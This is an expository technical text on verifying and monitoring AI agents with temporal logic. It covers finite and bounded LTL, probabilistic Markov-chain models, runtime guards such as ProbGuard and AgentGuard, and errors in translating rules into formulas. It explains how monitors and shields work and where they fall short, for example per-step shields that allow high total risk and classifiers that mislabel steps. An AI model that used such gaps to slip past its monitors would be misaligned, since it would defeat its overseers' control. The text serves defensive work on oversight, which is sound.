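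If we could watch a run forever and the verdict always stayed at "not yet known", the agent would have satisfied G p, which supports the common intuition that a long time without a violation is a good sign. The agent would have failed F p. We would learn nothing about GF p or FG p, because their verdict is "not yet known" throughout every run.

Bauer and colleagues show how to build the smallest possible monitor for any LTL formula, one that reports "true" or "false" as soon as the verdict is certain. They tested the method on 97 usable LTL formulas from the real specifications behind the pattern catalogue by Dwyer and colleagues. For 43 of these formulas, the monitor had only one state, "not yet known", so it could never reach a verdict. Their paper later gives the number as 44, perhaps by confusion with the percentage. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) proposes a finer set of truth values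 because so many formulas never get a verdict.

The other 54 monitors were small, with about as many states as the formula had symbols, although in the worst case a monitor's size can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length. Developers can therefore test a requirement with little computation by building its monitor before they run the agent. If the monitor has only one state and that state is undecided, no finite log can confirm or refute the formula.

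### Runs that end

When an agent cancels a reservation, its run has a last step. De Giacomo and Vardi describe a version of LTL for such finite runs, LTLf, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). LTLf has the same formulas as LTL, but "eventually" means at this step or a later one in the run, and "always" means at every step from this one to the last. Each formula is true or false of a completed run. Zhu argues in a talk on synthesising agent strategies, *On the Power of LTLf in Assured Autonomy* (2023), that this logic suits AI agents because they complete one task after another instead of working on one forever. MENTOR's booking rules also use this finite-run interpretation.

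The formula X p is false at the last step of a run, since there is no next step at which p could hold. So if the log of the three agents ends with the transfer to the Weather agent, te3 is false when we translate it with X. A developer who wants to allow this ending can write ¬X ¬p instead, which means "if there is a next step, p holds there".

A bigger change affects GF p and FG p. Let n be the last step of the run.

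1. If GF p is true, then F p is true at step n, so p holds at n; if FG p is true, then p holds at every step from some step on, which includes n.
2. If p holds at n, then F p is true at every step, which gives GF p, and G p is true at n, which gives FG p.
3. Both formulas are therefore equivalent to "p holds at the last step".

The chain of implications from G p to F p still holds on a finite log, but its two middle formulas, FG p and GF p, now both require only that p hold at the last step. An office assistant that opens the inbox only at its last step therefore satisfies GF inbox, while one that has the inbox open at every step except the last, when it logs out, violates it. Neither result depends much on whether the assistant returns to the inbox regularly.

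GF p and FG p also coincide on a finite log if we keep ordinary LTL and extend the log to an infinite one. If we repeat the final state forever, as Alpern and Schneider do, both formulas are true when p holds in the final state and false otherwise. If we instead append an endless series of dummy events in which p is false, both are always false.

Benchmarks that treat each task as a separate episode have the same limitation if they grade only the final state. For example, τ-bench's check of the final database can show that the agent left the right result, but it cannot distinguish an agent that had settled on that result from one that kept changing the entry and happened to stop when it was correct.

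De Giacomo and Vardi note that the problem arises only when G and F are nested directly. The response property G(request → F response) is still useful on finite runs, where it means that every request gets a response before the run ends. A monitor cannot report a missing response until the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez therefore leave rules with an open "eventually" out of the checks that AgentLTL makes before each tool call, and evaluate them on the completed run.

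### Adding numbers

For agents that keep running, the usual solution is to put a number into the requirement. F≤k p means that p holds now or within the next k steps. "At least once in every 100 steps" is written G F≤99 p, since the current step and the next 99 make 100. "From step 500 on" means p holds at step 500 and every later step.

| Requirement | Version with a bound | A log refutes it with | A log confirms it with |
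|---|---|---|---|
| G p | p at steps 0 to 999 | one step without p among them | 1,000 steps with p |
| F p | p at one of the steps 0 to 49 | 50 steps without p | one step with p among them |
| GF p | p at least once in every 100 steps | 100 steps in a row without p | – |
| FG p | p at every step from 500 on | one step without p, at step 500 or later | – |

All four versions are always properties. The first two are also guarantee properties, like the earlier report with a ten-step deadline. A finite log can refute G p even without a bound, but it can confirm G p only with one.

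Monitoring the third version takes only a counter that goes up by one at every step and returns to zero when p holds. If the counter reaches 100, the agent has broken the rule. The agent from the earlier example checks in at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After step 128, its next check-in is at step 256, so the monitor raises the alarm at step 228.

The bounds also let a finite log once again show the difference between returning to p and settling on p. If p is true at even-numbered steps and false at odd-numbered ones, the agent keeps the rule about 100 steps but breaks the rule about step 500 at step 501.

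The effect of a time limit is well known outside AI. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) observed that a requirement to respond within a certain time has many characteristics of a safety property. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 2020) considers "eventually" not very useful in practice, because people want a result within, say, two seconds.

The bounded versions of F p, GF p and FG p are stricter than the originals, so a log that refutes a bounded version does not refute the original. An agent that checks the inbox every 120 steps violates the 100-step bound but satisfies GF inbox. For some systems, no bound works. For example, every run of the agent whose outside tool may change once satisfies FG p, but for every k, there is a run in which the change comes after step k.

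One can require that some bound exists without choosing a number. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2007), in *From liveness to promptness*, note that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within k steps" for an unknown k, and they introduce a logic with an operator for this. That helps when one has a model of the system, but a log cannot refute such a requirement, because k may be larger than the longest delay in the log.

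### Choosing the bound

The best reason for a bound is the harm a delay would do. Suppose a tank at the waterworks overflows 30 minutes after a pump fails, and the operator needs 10 minutes to react. The monitoring agent must then report at least every 20 minutes. If no step takes longer than 12 seconds, "at least one report in every 100 steps" is strict enough. This calculation depends on the length of a step, so it is safer to state the bound in minutes and record the time of every event. The benchmark logs that Kekatos and colleagues examined contain no timestamps, so they could not show that an agent broke a rule such as "within 24 hours of the user's consent".

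Without such a reason, a designer can base the bound on the agent's behaviour. A proof may supply a number. For example, if check-ins are proved to always recur in a model with 50 states that lack one, every gap is at most 50 steps. Otherwise, the designer can measure the longest gap in runs that people judged acceptable and add a margin. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, by Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), assigns each run a value, such as its longest response time, instead of a yes or no. It is also sensible to record such values in logs, because anyone who later prefers a different bound can compare it with the recorded value without another test. A logged response time of 120 steps shows that the run's maximum is at least 120, but not that it is exactly 120, because a later response may take longer.

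A bound that is too tight makes the monitor flag agents that do nothing wrong. If the agent at the waterworks must report once every 10 steps, it spends at least 10% of its steps on reports, compared with 1% for once every 100. It also breaks the 10-step rule whenever a single repair takes longer than usual. A bound that is too tight does more harm if a violation ends the run. Elkoussy and Perez compared agents without a guard, agents that received a warning when they broke a rule, and agents whose run ended after three violations of the same rule. The warnings improved compliance with five of seven models. Ending the run gave the lowest compliance with three models according to the detailed results, or four according to the text, because the agents could no longer recover. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average compliance score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.60 without a guard, 0.87 with warnings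 and 0.53 when violations ended the run.

If the bound is too loose, the alarm comes too late to help. At 12 seconds per step, an agent that must report once in every 10,000 steps can stay silent for 33 hours while the tank overflows. A loose bound also allows useless work. On the tasks that Elkoussy and Perez designed, a small model made 50.5 tool calls on average, often calling the same tools repeatedly without making progress. After training on the compliance score, it averaged 9.1 calls and solved 57% of the tasks, up from 13%.

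A bound also has to fit the length of the tests. If each tool call is one step, no run within MENTOR's limit of 40 calls can break the rule about 100 steps or the rule about step 500, so checking these rules requires longer runs.

Some useful bounds limit how often something happens instead of setting a deadline. The rule "p in at least 95 of every 100 steps" allows occasional failures, but it is still an always property, because 100 recorded steps with six failures refute it. To check it, the monitor has to count failures. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, distinguishes "an alarm goes off within k steps", which an ordinary temporal formula can express, from a limit on the rate of false alarms over a moving window. For the rate limit, it recommends a logic or language that can calculate with numbers.

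### Runs cut off by a step limit

Benchmarks stop agents that take too long. Elkoussy and Perez allowed 10d + 10 tool calls at difficulty d, which means between 20 and 60. Suppose that an agent has made 60 calls without finishing when the limit stops it. The three ways of reading a log give different results:

- For F finished, the three-valued verdict is "not yet known".
- In the logic for finite runs, F finished is false, because this logic takes the last recorded step for the end of the run.
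- For F≤59 finished, the verdict is "false" in both, and no continuation could change it.

A failing grade for this run is therefore correct if it means "did not finish within 60 calls", but it does not show that the agent would never have finished. In the retail test by Sah and colleagues, a limit of 15 turns would have missed some successes that appeared with a limit of 30. Raising the limit to 80 produced no further successes, which suggests that an even higher limit would not have helped much but does not prove that no run would have succeeded later. For this reason, the log has to record whether the agent or the limit ended the run.

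Sometimes the agent appears to be stuck, for instance because it has made the same call with the same arguments 20 times. In a finite model, a repeated state proves that the system can loop forever, and the cycle search relies on this. Bauer and colleagues explain that this reasoning fails for logs because they usually contain only part of the system's state. The log of the waterworks agent may alternate between CALL and TIMEOUT while an unrecorded counter approaches the limit at which the agent gives up and raises an alarm. For a language-model agent, the message history also grows with every call, so the model's input is never exactly the same twice. Showing that the loop has no exit requires examining the program, as Hou and colleagues did when they searched agents' code for loops without an effective limit.

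A finite log can refute the requirement "eventually p" only if p has become impossible. For example, the travel agent can no longer make a booking if it cancels its train reservation for a short trip and the rules then allow neither a flight nor another train. The log shows this failure only in combination with the rules, which exclude every continuation that would have led to a booking.

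## Agents whose next step is random

A log records only one run of an agent, and the agent may act differently the next time it gets the same request. This is because a language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random. Ordinary model checking doesn't account for these probabilities, so a single bad run refutes a formula even if that run will almost never happen. With the probabilities, one can instead calculate how likely a run is to satisfy the formula.

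### One violation in a thousand steps

Suppose an agent follows a rule at each step with probability 0.999, independently of all other steps. The probability of k steps without a violation is then 0.999^k.

| Steps | Chance of no violation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% |

Let p mean that the current step complies. On an endless run, the four basic formulas have the following probabilities:

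- G p has probability 0, because the chance of k clean steps shrinks towards zero as k grows.
- FG p also has probability 0. For each step n, the chance of no violation from n on is 0, and adding up these zeros for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on still gives 0.
- GF p has probability 1. It fails only if every step from some point on is a violation, and the chance of k violations in a row is 0.001 multiplied by itself k times.
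- F p has probability 1, since GF p implies it.

A requirement that holds with probability 1 can still fail on some runs. For example, F p can hold with probability 1 even though a run where p is false at every step remains possible. An ordinary model checker would report that run as a counterexample.

### Errors that come together

The probabilities of 0 and 1 above do not require the steps to be fully independent. If the chance of a violation at every step is at least some fixed positive number, whatever happened before, then G p and FG p have probability 0. If the chance of compliance has such a lower bound, then GF p and F p have probability 1.

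An average of 0.999 over many runs does not establish either condition. For example, two agents could both have this average at every step. The first misreads the rule in one run out of 1,000 and violates it at every step of that run, but follows it in the other 999. Its chance of a run without a violation is 99.9%, however long the run, and all four formulas have probability 99.9%. The second violates the rule exactly once in every block of 1,000 steps, at a random place in the block, so its chance of completing its first 1,000 steps without a violation is zero.

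However the steps are correlated, the chance of at least one violation is at most the sum of the chances of a violation at each step. *AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) uses this sum to bound the chance that an agent leaves its safe operating range within a fixed number of steps. If the chance is 0.001 at each step, the bound for 100 steps is 10%, close to the 9.5% for independent steps. For 1,000 steps the bound is 100%, so it no longer rules out any probability.

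Correlation also matters when a guard relies on fallible detectors. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of the private data in an agent's messages. Only 0.01% would get past both if their errors were independent, but this rises to 1% if they fail on the same unusual formats. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute upper bounds on the probability of a policy violation that hold however such detectors' judgements are correlated. They report a better trade-off between security and usefulness than earlier methods on benchmarks for agents that use terminals and tools.

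The error rate may also change during a run. Suppose an agent learns from corrections, its errors are independent, and its chance of an error at step n, starting at n = 2, is 1/n². It has a 50% chance of never making an error, and with probability 1 it makes only finitely many, so FG p has probability 1. If the chance is 1/n instead, it still falls to zero, but with probability 1 the agent makes infinitely many errors, so FG p has probability 0.

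A shield that blocks every violation raises the chance of compliance to 1 at each step, so G p holds on every run. An imperfect shield only delays violations. If it independently catches 99% of the violations in the first example, the chance of 1,000 clean steps rises from 37% to 99%, but the chance of 100,000 clean steps is only 37%, and G p still has probability 0 over an endless run.

### Where a random run ends up

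A Markov chain is a model in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next state, regardless of how the run reached the current one. In a finite chain, the long-run behaviour depends on sets of states called bottom strongly connected components, or bottom components. The chain can get from any state in a bottom component to any other, and it can never leave the component.

The main fact, a lemma in *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL* (2018), is that with probability 1, a run of a finite chain enters a bottom component and then visits every state in that component infinitely often. The run must enter one because every state has a path into some bottom component. Since there are finitely many states, there is a number of steps N and a probability q > 0 such that, from any state, the run enters a bottom component within N steps with probability at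 least q. The probability of still being outside after kN steps is therefore at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows. The same argument inside a bottom component shows that the run keeps returning to each state there.

Recurrence and convergence therefore depend only on the bottom components:

- GF p has the probability that the run enters a bottom component with at least one state where p holds.
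- FG p has the probability that the run enters a bottom component where p holds in every state.

An office assistant that learns to file invoices may serve as an example. Here p means that it files the current invoice correctly.

| State | p | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LEARNING | false | LEARNING 90%, GOOD 8%, MIXED 1 1.5%, BAD 0.5% |
| GOOD | true | GOOD |
| MIXED 1 | true | MIXED 1 or MIXED 2, 50% each |
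| MIXED 2 | false | MIXED 1 or MIXED 2, 50% each |
| BAD | false | BAD |

The bottom components are GOOD alone, BAD alone, and the two MIXED states together. At each step in LEARNING, the assistant has a 10% chance of leaving, including an 8% chance of moving to GOOD, so FG p has probability 80%. GF p has probability 95% because the MIXED component also contains a state where p holds. Changing the two 50% figures in the MIXED states to 99% and 1% would change how often the assistant makes mistakes, but not the probability of FG p or GF p.

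Katoen stresses in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* that whether a probability is exactly 1 in a finite Markov chain depends only on which transitions are possible. For this question, even the chances of leaving LEARNING do not matter. According to *Regular Model Checking for Systems with Effectively Regular Reachability Relation* (2025), a target in such a chain is reached infinitely often with probability 1 exactly if no run stops and the target remains reachable from every reachable state. For endless runs, this condition is AG EF p, the branching-time requirement that a reply always remain possible.

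The waterworks agent illustrates this result and its sensitivity to small changes in the model. If each call to the sensor times out with probability 10%, all four states of the agent's model form one bottom component, and GF report has probability 1. The fairness assumption is no longer necessary, because endless alternation between CALL and TIMEOUT has probability 0. If each timeout also has a one-in-a-million chance of permanently locking the agent out, the locked state becomes the only bottom component. GF report then has probability 0, even though the lockout takes ten million calls on average.

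For other LTL formulas, the standard method combines the chain with a deterministic automaton. *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (2020) uses Rabin automata, which can handle FG p deterministically because their acceptance condition is richer than that of Büchi automata. Again with probability 1, runs that satisfy the formula end up in "good" bottom components of the combined chain, and the others end up in "bad" ones.

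The argument fails for infinite chains. For example, a help desk's backlog might have no upper limit. At each step, it falls by one request with probability 0.6 or grows by one with probability 0.4, except that an empty backlog stays empty until the next request arrives. With probability 1, the backlog is then empty infinitely often. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the possible transitions unchanged, but the backlog is then empty only finitely often with probability 1. A language-model agent whose message history keeps growing also has no obvious finite set of states, so someone has to decide which details of the history to keep.

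### Learning a model from runs

Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, proposes software that builds such a model while the agent works. It has four parts:

1. A monitor turns the agent's raw inputs and outputs into events, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Developers choose the states by hand.
2. A learner counts these events and updates a Markov decision process, in which the agent chooses an action and the probabilities of the next state depend on that choice.
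3. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, answers questions about the updated model.
4. A dashboard shows the answers and can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

AgentGuard's example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools and sometimes gets into loops. Its states include "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". AgentGuard can compute the highest probability of success, the lowest expected number of cycles before the run ends, and the highest probability that the agent never writes a fix (G ¬write_fix).

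In a Markov decision process, the highest probability of success assumes that the agent makes the best choice in every state, and the lowest assumes that it makes the worst. RepairAgent may do neither. To predict its actual chance of success, the model must include how often it chooses each action, which turns the decision process into a Markov chain.

A small chain shows how to compute the chance of success within a budget. Suppose that after COLLECT the agent collects more information half the time and moves to TRY the other half. After TRY, it has fixed the bug with probability 40%, returns to COLLECT with probability 50% and gives up with probability 10%. Let C(k) and T(k) be the chances of a fix within k more steps from COLLECT and TRY. Both are 0 for k = 0, and

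C(k + 1) = 0.5 C(k) + 0.5 T(k),
T(k + 1) = 0.4 + 0.5 C(k).

Starting from COLLECT, the chance of reaching "fixed" is 20% within two steps, 40% within four and 69% within ten. Without a step limit, the chance of ending in "fixed" instead of "given up" is 80%. If a run is in COLLECT with only two steps left, an operator can decide whether a 20% chance justifies continuing.

Koohestani built a working prototype in Python and applied it to RepairAgent. The paper shows that the parts fit together, but it does not measure how well the predicted probabilities matched what happened, or whether the predictions helped anyone stop a hopeless run earlier.

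### Warnings before a violation

Wang and Wei (2025) test this kind of prediction in *ProbGuard*. ProbGuard learns a Markov chain from recorded runs before the agent goes into use. During a run, it looks up the current state, computes the probability that the rest of the run will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold θ.

In the ProbGuard example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A state consists of three yes-or-no values: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time is up. In the recorded runs, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and 31 times it then turned the stove on, so this transition has a probability of 16.85%. Suppose the robot plans to leave with the stove on, and the chance of staying safe is 0.86. Because this is below the threshold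 θ = 0.9, ProbGuard adds a warning to the language model's prompt, and the robot can turn off the stove before it leaves.

Wang and Wei first tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system made of neural networks and hand-written rules. Apollo contains no language model, but ProbGuard can still monitor it because it needs only the sequence of states. In seven simulated scenarios that led to a collision or a traffic violation, the warning always came before the event. Wang and Wei also counted false alarms on safe runs from six other scenarios.

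| Threshold θ | Shortest warning (s) | Longest warning (s) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 15.84 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 23.02 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 38.66 | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, is of little use because at that threshold ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe test. At θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms, but in one scenario the warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead on average, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds ProbGuard takes to compute its answer.

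The household tests used an agent based on GPT-4o mini. ProbGuard either stopped the run or sent the agent a warning and let it continue.

| Intervention | Unsafe (%) | Completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63 | 59.38 |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17 | 48.96 |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35 | 41.14 |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20 | 20.31 |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60 | 10.42 |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07 | 47.74 |

Stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. The warning preserved four fifths of the completed tasks and removed about two thirds of the unsafe behaviour. As with MENTOR, agents completed more tasks when advised than when blocked.

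These results are evidence that the warnings were useful, but they don't show that the probabilities were accurate. Wang and Wei learned each chain from 30 runs. They calculate that the driving chains would need between 185 and 1,016 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth. The household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for a stronger guarantee that covers more properties. These guarantees assume that the chosen states capture everything relevant to the future. If the robot is more likely to forget the stove after a long conversation, and no state records the conversation's length, more runs will not correct the error.

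A learned chain's answers for GF and FG can also depend on transitions too rare to appear in the data. Thirty runs at the waterworks would almost certainly contain no lockout, so a chain based on the raw counts would omit it and give GF report probability 1. ProbGuard can instead add 1 to the count of every transition that the developers consider possible. If they include the lockout, GF report has probability 0, so the answer depends on their judgment rather than on the data. Omitting the lockout has less effect on questions with a time limit, because the true chance of a lockout within 1,000 calls is only 0.01%.

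### Low risk at each decision, high risk over the run

A shield can limit the risk of each action and still allow a high total risk. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proves this for a common kind of shield that allows an action if the chance of avoiding danger afterwards is at least λ times the chance after the safest available action. Both chances are calculated assuming that the agent makes the safest choices from then on.

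His example is abstract, but one can fill it in with a coding agent that has two ways to fix a live system:

- A quick patch destroys customer data with probability 10%. Otherwise it changes nothing, and the agent is back where it started.
- A full release destroys the data with probability 1%. Otherwise it fixes the system and the run ends safely.

Let λ be 0.9. With the full release, the chance of avoiding data loss is 99%. If the agent tries the quick patch once and then makes a full release, the chance is 0.9 × 0.99 = 89.1%. This equals λ times 99%, so the shield allows the quick patch. But after a harmless failure the agent faces the same choice, and the shield allows the quick patch again.

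If the agent chooses the quick patch with probability a each time, the chance of data loss over the whole run is

1 − (1 − a) × 0.99 / (1 − 0.9a).

| Chance of choosing the quick patch | Chance of data loss over the run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 48% |
| 99% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% |

The calculation at each decision is correct but rests on a false assumption about later decisions. Cano Córdoba also discusses shields with an absolute threshold, which allow an action only if the chance of avoiding danger is at least λ itself. With λ = 0.85, such a shield would also allow the quick patch every time. ProbGuard avoids this mistake because it learns how the agent actually behaves from recorded runs. If the agent nearly always chose the quick patch in those runs, the learned chain would show a high risk from the start.

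A shield could also keep a risk budget for the whole run. The quick patch adds 9.9 percentage points to the lowest achievable risk of 1%. If the shield deducts this from a budget of 10 points, the agent can try the quick patch once and must then make a full release. The total risk is at most 11% (1% plus the budget), whatever the agent chooses. Like the original shield, this one requires the true probabilities.

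### Expected time to finish

A ranking function must decrease at every step, but a step that fails at random may not decrease it. *AI Harness* contains a version that only has to decrease on average. It uses a function W of the state that is never negative and is zero at the goal. Suppose that at every step before the goal, whatever has happened so far, W decreases by at least δ in expectation, where δ is a fixed positive number. Then the expected number of steps to the goal is at most W₀/δ, where W₀ is the starting value of W.

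The proof adds up the expected decreases in W. Each step before the goal lowers W by at least δ on average, so the total expected decrease is at least δ times the expected number of steps. W starts at W₀ and cannot go below zero, so the total expected decrease is at most W₀. The expected number of steps is therefore at most W₀/δ.

For the help desk, W can be the number of open requests. At each step, W falls by one with probability 0.6 and grows by one with probability 0.4, so it falls by 0.2 on average. With 12 open requests, the expected time until the desk has none is at most 12/0.2 = 60 steps. The desk therefore empties with probability 1, and the chance that this takes 600 steps or more is at most 10%. If both probabilities were 0.5, the desk would still empty with probability 1, but the expected time would be infinite.

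In the bug-repair chain, W can be set to 6 at COLLECT, 4 at TRY and 0 at either ending. Its expected value then falls by exactly 1 per step until the run ends, so a run that starts at COLLECT takes six steps on average to fix the bug or give up. No such W exists for the fix alone, because the agent never fixes the bug in 20% of runs.

Zhong and Zhu note that applying the bound to an AI system requires a defensible W and a measured or justified value of δ for the actual agent. Their experiments did not measure δ. In 428 of their runs, the agent could not see which of its storage systems was valid. It broke no operating rule and completed no task in those runs, just as an idle agent would.

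### How many clean runs are enough?

Often the only evidence for a low failure rate is a series of test runs without a failure. If each run fails independently with probability r, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. If this chance is 5% or less, n runs without a failure rule out a failure rate of r or more with 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
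| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

As a rule of thumb, n runs without a violation support an upper bound of 3/n on the probability of a violation. The 428 clean runs in Zhong and Zhu's experiment support a bound of 0.7% for runs of the same kind. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs if none fails and about 4,740 if one does.

Each run counts as one sample, because its steps share a prompt, a customer and earlier mistakes. One clean run of 3,000 steps therefore can't replace 3,000 clean runs. The bound also applies only to runs of the tested length, so clean runs of 40 steps provide little evidence about an agent that will work for 40,000 steps.

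The inference also requires that the tests resemble later use. Suppose 3,000 test runs were clean, but only 30 of them involved refunds. For refunds alone, the tests are consistent with a failure rate as high as 9.5%. If half of next month's customers want refunds, the overall rate could be almost 5%, although the tests seemed to support a limit of 0.1%. Attackers can raise the rate further, because they look for inputs on which the agent fails and then use them repeatedly.

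Updating the language model makes earlier tests an even less reliable guide to behavior in use, because the old runs come from a different agent. Zhong and Zhu warn against treating a frequency from one finite experiment as a guaranteed bound. Koohestani cites changing conditions as a reason to keep learning during use, but a learner that simply adds new counts to old ones adapts slowly. If a tool call succeeded in 900 of 1,000 cases before an update and succeeds only half the time afterwards, the combined estimate after 100 more calls is still about 86%.

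## Whether the formula says what was meant

Proofs, monitors and test statistics all start from a formula that somebody has to write, and some program has to decide at every step whether its propositions are true. An agent can therefore satisfy the formula and still do what its owner wanted to prevent. The formula may not mean the same as the rule it came from, the monitor may record a failed booking as confirmed, or the harm may be something that no proposition covers.

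### How people misread the operators

LTL has few operators, but even people who work with it often get them wrong. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could translate formulas into English and English sentences into LTL, and whether they could tell if a given run satisfies a formula. In the first round, 90 students on a logic course wrote questions for one another, and the later rounds built on the questions that had exposed the most misunderstandings. The second round had 57 students from the following year's course. The third had 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, most of them in formal methods. In the fourth, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud as they answered.

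| Group | Errors, English to LTL | Errors, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them, and anyone who sets a requirement for an agent has to write one.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out the G. Without it, the rule about confirming deletions becomes delete → O confirm, which applies only at step 0. An agent that does anything else in its first step can then delete every file without asking. When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 mistook "until" for "weak until" at least once. Such a reader would think that (¬pay) U approved allows a run in which approval never comes.

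A subtler mistake concerns F. One question asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state. Applied to an agent that should pay exactly once, a typical wrong answer is

F(pay ∧ X G ¬pay).

People who write this seem to assume that F picks out the first payment. But F allows any payment, so the formula only requires that there be a last one, and an agent that charges the customer's card fifty times satisfies it. Four of the researchers' answers rested on this misreading, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper. A correct version is

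(¬pay) U (pay ∧ X G ¬pay).

The mistake also changes the requirement's class. The correct formula is an obligation property, which a second payment immediately violates. The wrong formula is a persistence property, so a monitor would still report "not yet known" after fifty payments.

The error rates come from questions chosen because they had caused trouble, and the participants had no tool that could show them example runs. Some errors came from ambiguous English. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the light is on at some point or that it switches from off to on, and 18 answers in the second round fitted a reading the researchers had not intended. A rule that starts "when a reservation becomes cancelled" has the same ambiguity. Tools do not catch every error, because a model checker finds no counterexample if the program contains the same mistake as the formula.

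### How well language models translate rules

Developers increasingly leave the translation of requirements into formulas to a language model. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times each, then judged all 450 formulas by hand.

| Model | Correct in a single attempt | Correct at least once in five |
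|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 87% |

The second column is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct formula among five candidates, which requires much of the skill the models were supposed to replace.

The models did worst on a requirement to permit manual override except under two special conditions. Only 17% of the formulas were correct. A typical wrong one requires the system to permit override when neither condition holds, but it requires nothing when one does. In a shop, the rule "refunds are allowed except during an audit" would become

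G(¬audit → refund_allowed)

when the prohibition is

G(audit → ¬refund_allowed).

A shop that allows refunds during every audit satisfies the first formula. A requirement's length was a poor predictor of how hard it was to translate. The models correctly translated a requirement with many propositions 87% of the time, but a short rule about phone calls only 27% of the time. Under that rule, the person who starts a call may talk and everyone else may only listen, and the models often left out one of the two halves.

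In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) used a larger test that needs no human judge. They generated 1,475 formulas, used fixed rules to turn each into stilted English, and had three language models paraphrase the result. The tested models had to recover the original formula from the English, and the tool Spot checked whether their answer was logically equivalent to it. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 69% of the 5,900 sentences, GPT-5.5 on 67% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 47%. Success rates were lower for larger and more deeply nested formulas.

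Most rules for agents are simpler than these randomly generated formulas, which contain up to nine nested temporal operators. Bayat and colleagues also inspected the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases by hand, which raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points. Much of the original failure may therefore have come from the paraphrasing, which suggests that language models can lose the meaning of a temporal rule even when they only reword it in English.

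In that test the propositions were placeholders such as "prop1", so the models never had to decide what "approved" means in a particular company's software, which is a separate difficulty. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, found that existing systems translated the logic reliably but struggled to connect the propositions to a specific environment. Picking the propositions out of a sentence is easier. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), the older model GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the propositions in 112 aerospace requirements but often combined them wrongly.

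Correct syntax is weak evidence that a formula translates a requirement correctly. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that, when translating requirements in context, produced well-formed formulas in 93.7% of cases but formulas with the intended meaning in only 27.8%.

### Finding a wrong formula

Checking by hand helps, but it can miss errors too. For SOTERIA, a language model drafted the rules and tool contracts, and He and colleagues inspected them. They also went through each policy clause by clause to check that every enforceable rule about changing data had a formula. The three sets are small, with 24, 33 and 41 formulas, and each took a few hours. The later audit of the results still found missing and wrongly encoded rules, and it may have missed others.

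Translating the formula back into English can expose some errors. In the control system that Bayat and colleagues built, a program does this by fixed rules, and the user must approve the English version before the system acts on it. Because the rules are fixed, the program cannot hide a mistake in the formula, as a language model might. But the user still has to notice that "at some point the agent pays and from the next step on never pays" allows earlier payments, so it does not mean "the agent pays exactly once".

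Short example runs make that difference easier to see. For "exactly once", three runs are enough, with zero, one and two payments. The rule should reject the first and third, but the wrong formula accepts the third. For the rule about deletions, a run with an unconfirmed deletion at step 5 reveals the missing G. MENTOR's translation loop uses test runs in this way, although a language model invents them. A person who knows the business is a better source, because judging whether the agent behaved acceptably requires no knowledge of logic.

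### When the monitor mislabels a step

Even a correct formula depends on the labels the monitor receives. The proposition "booking confirmed" is easy to evaluate if the airline's system returns a status code, but harder if the tool returns "We have received your request". Some propositions, such as "this message contains private data", usually need a classifier, which makes mistakes.

Suppose an agent sends 10,000 messages, and 20 of them contain private data. A classifier flags 95% of those 20, but also 1% of the harmless messages. It catches 19 leaks, misses one and raises about 100 false alarms, so only 16% of its alarms are real. If each alarm stops the agent, the classifier interrupts it without cause about five times for every leak it stops.

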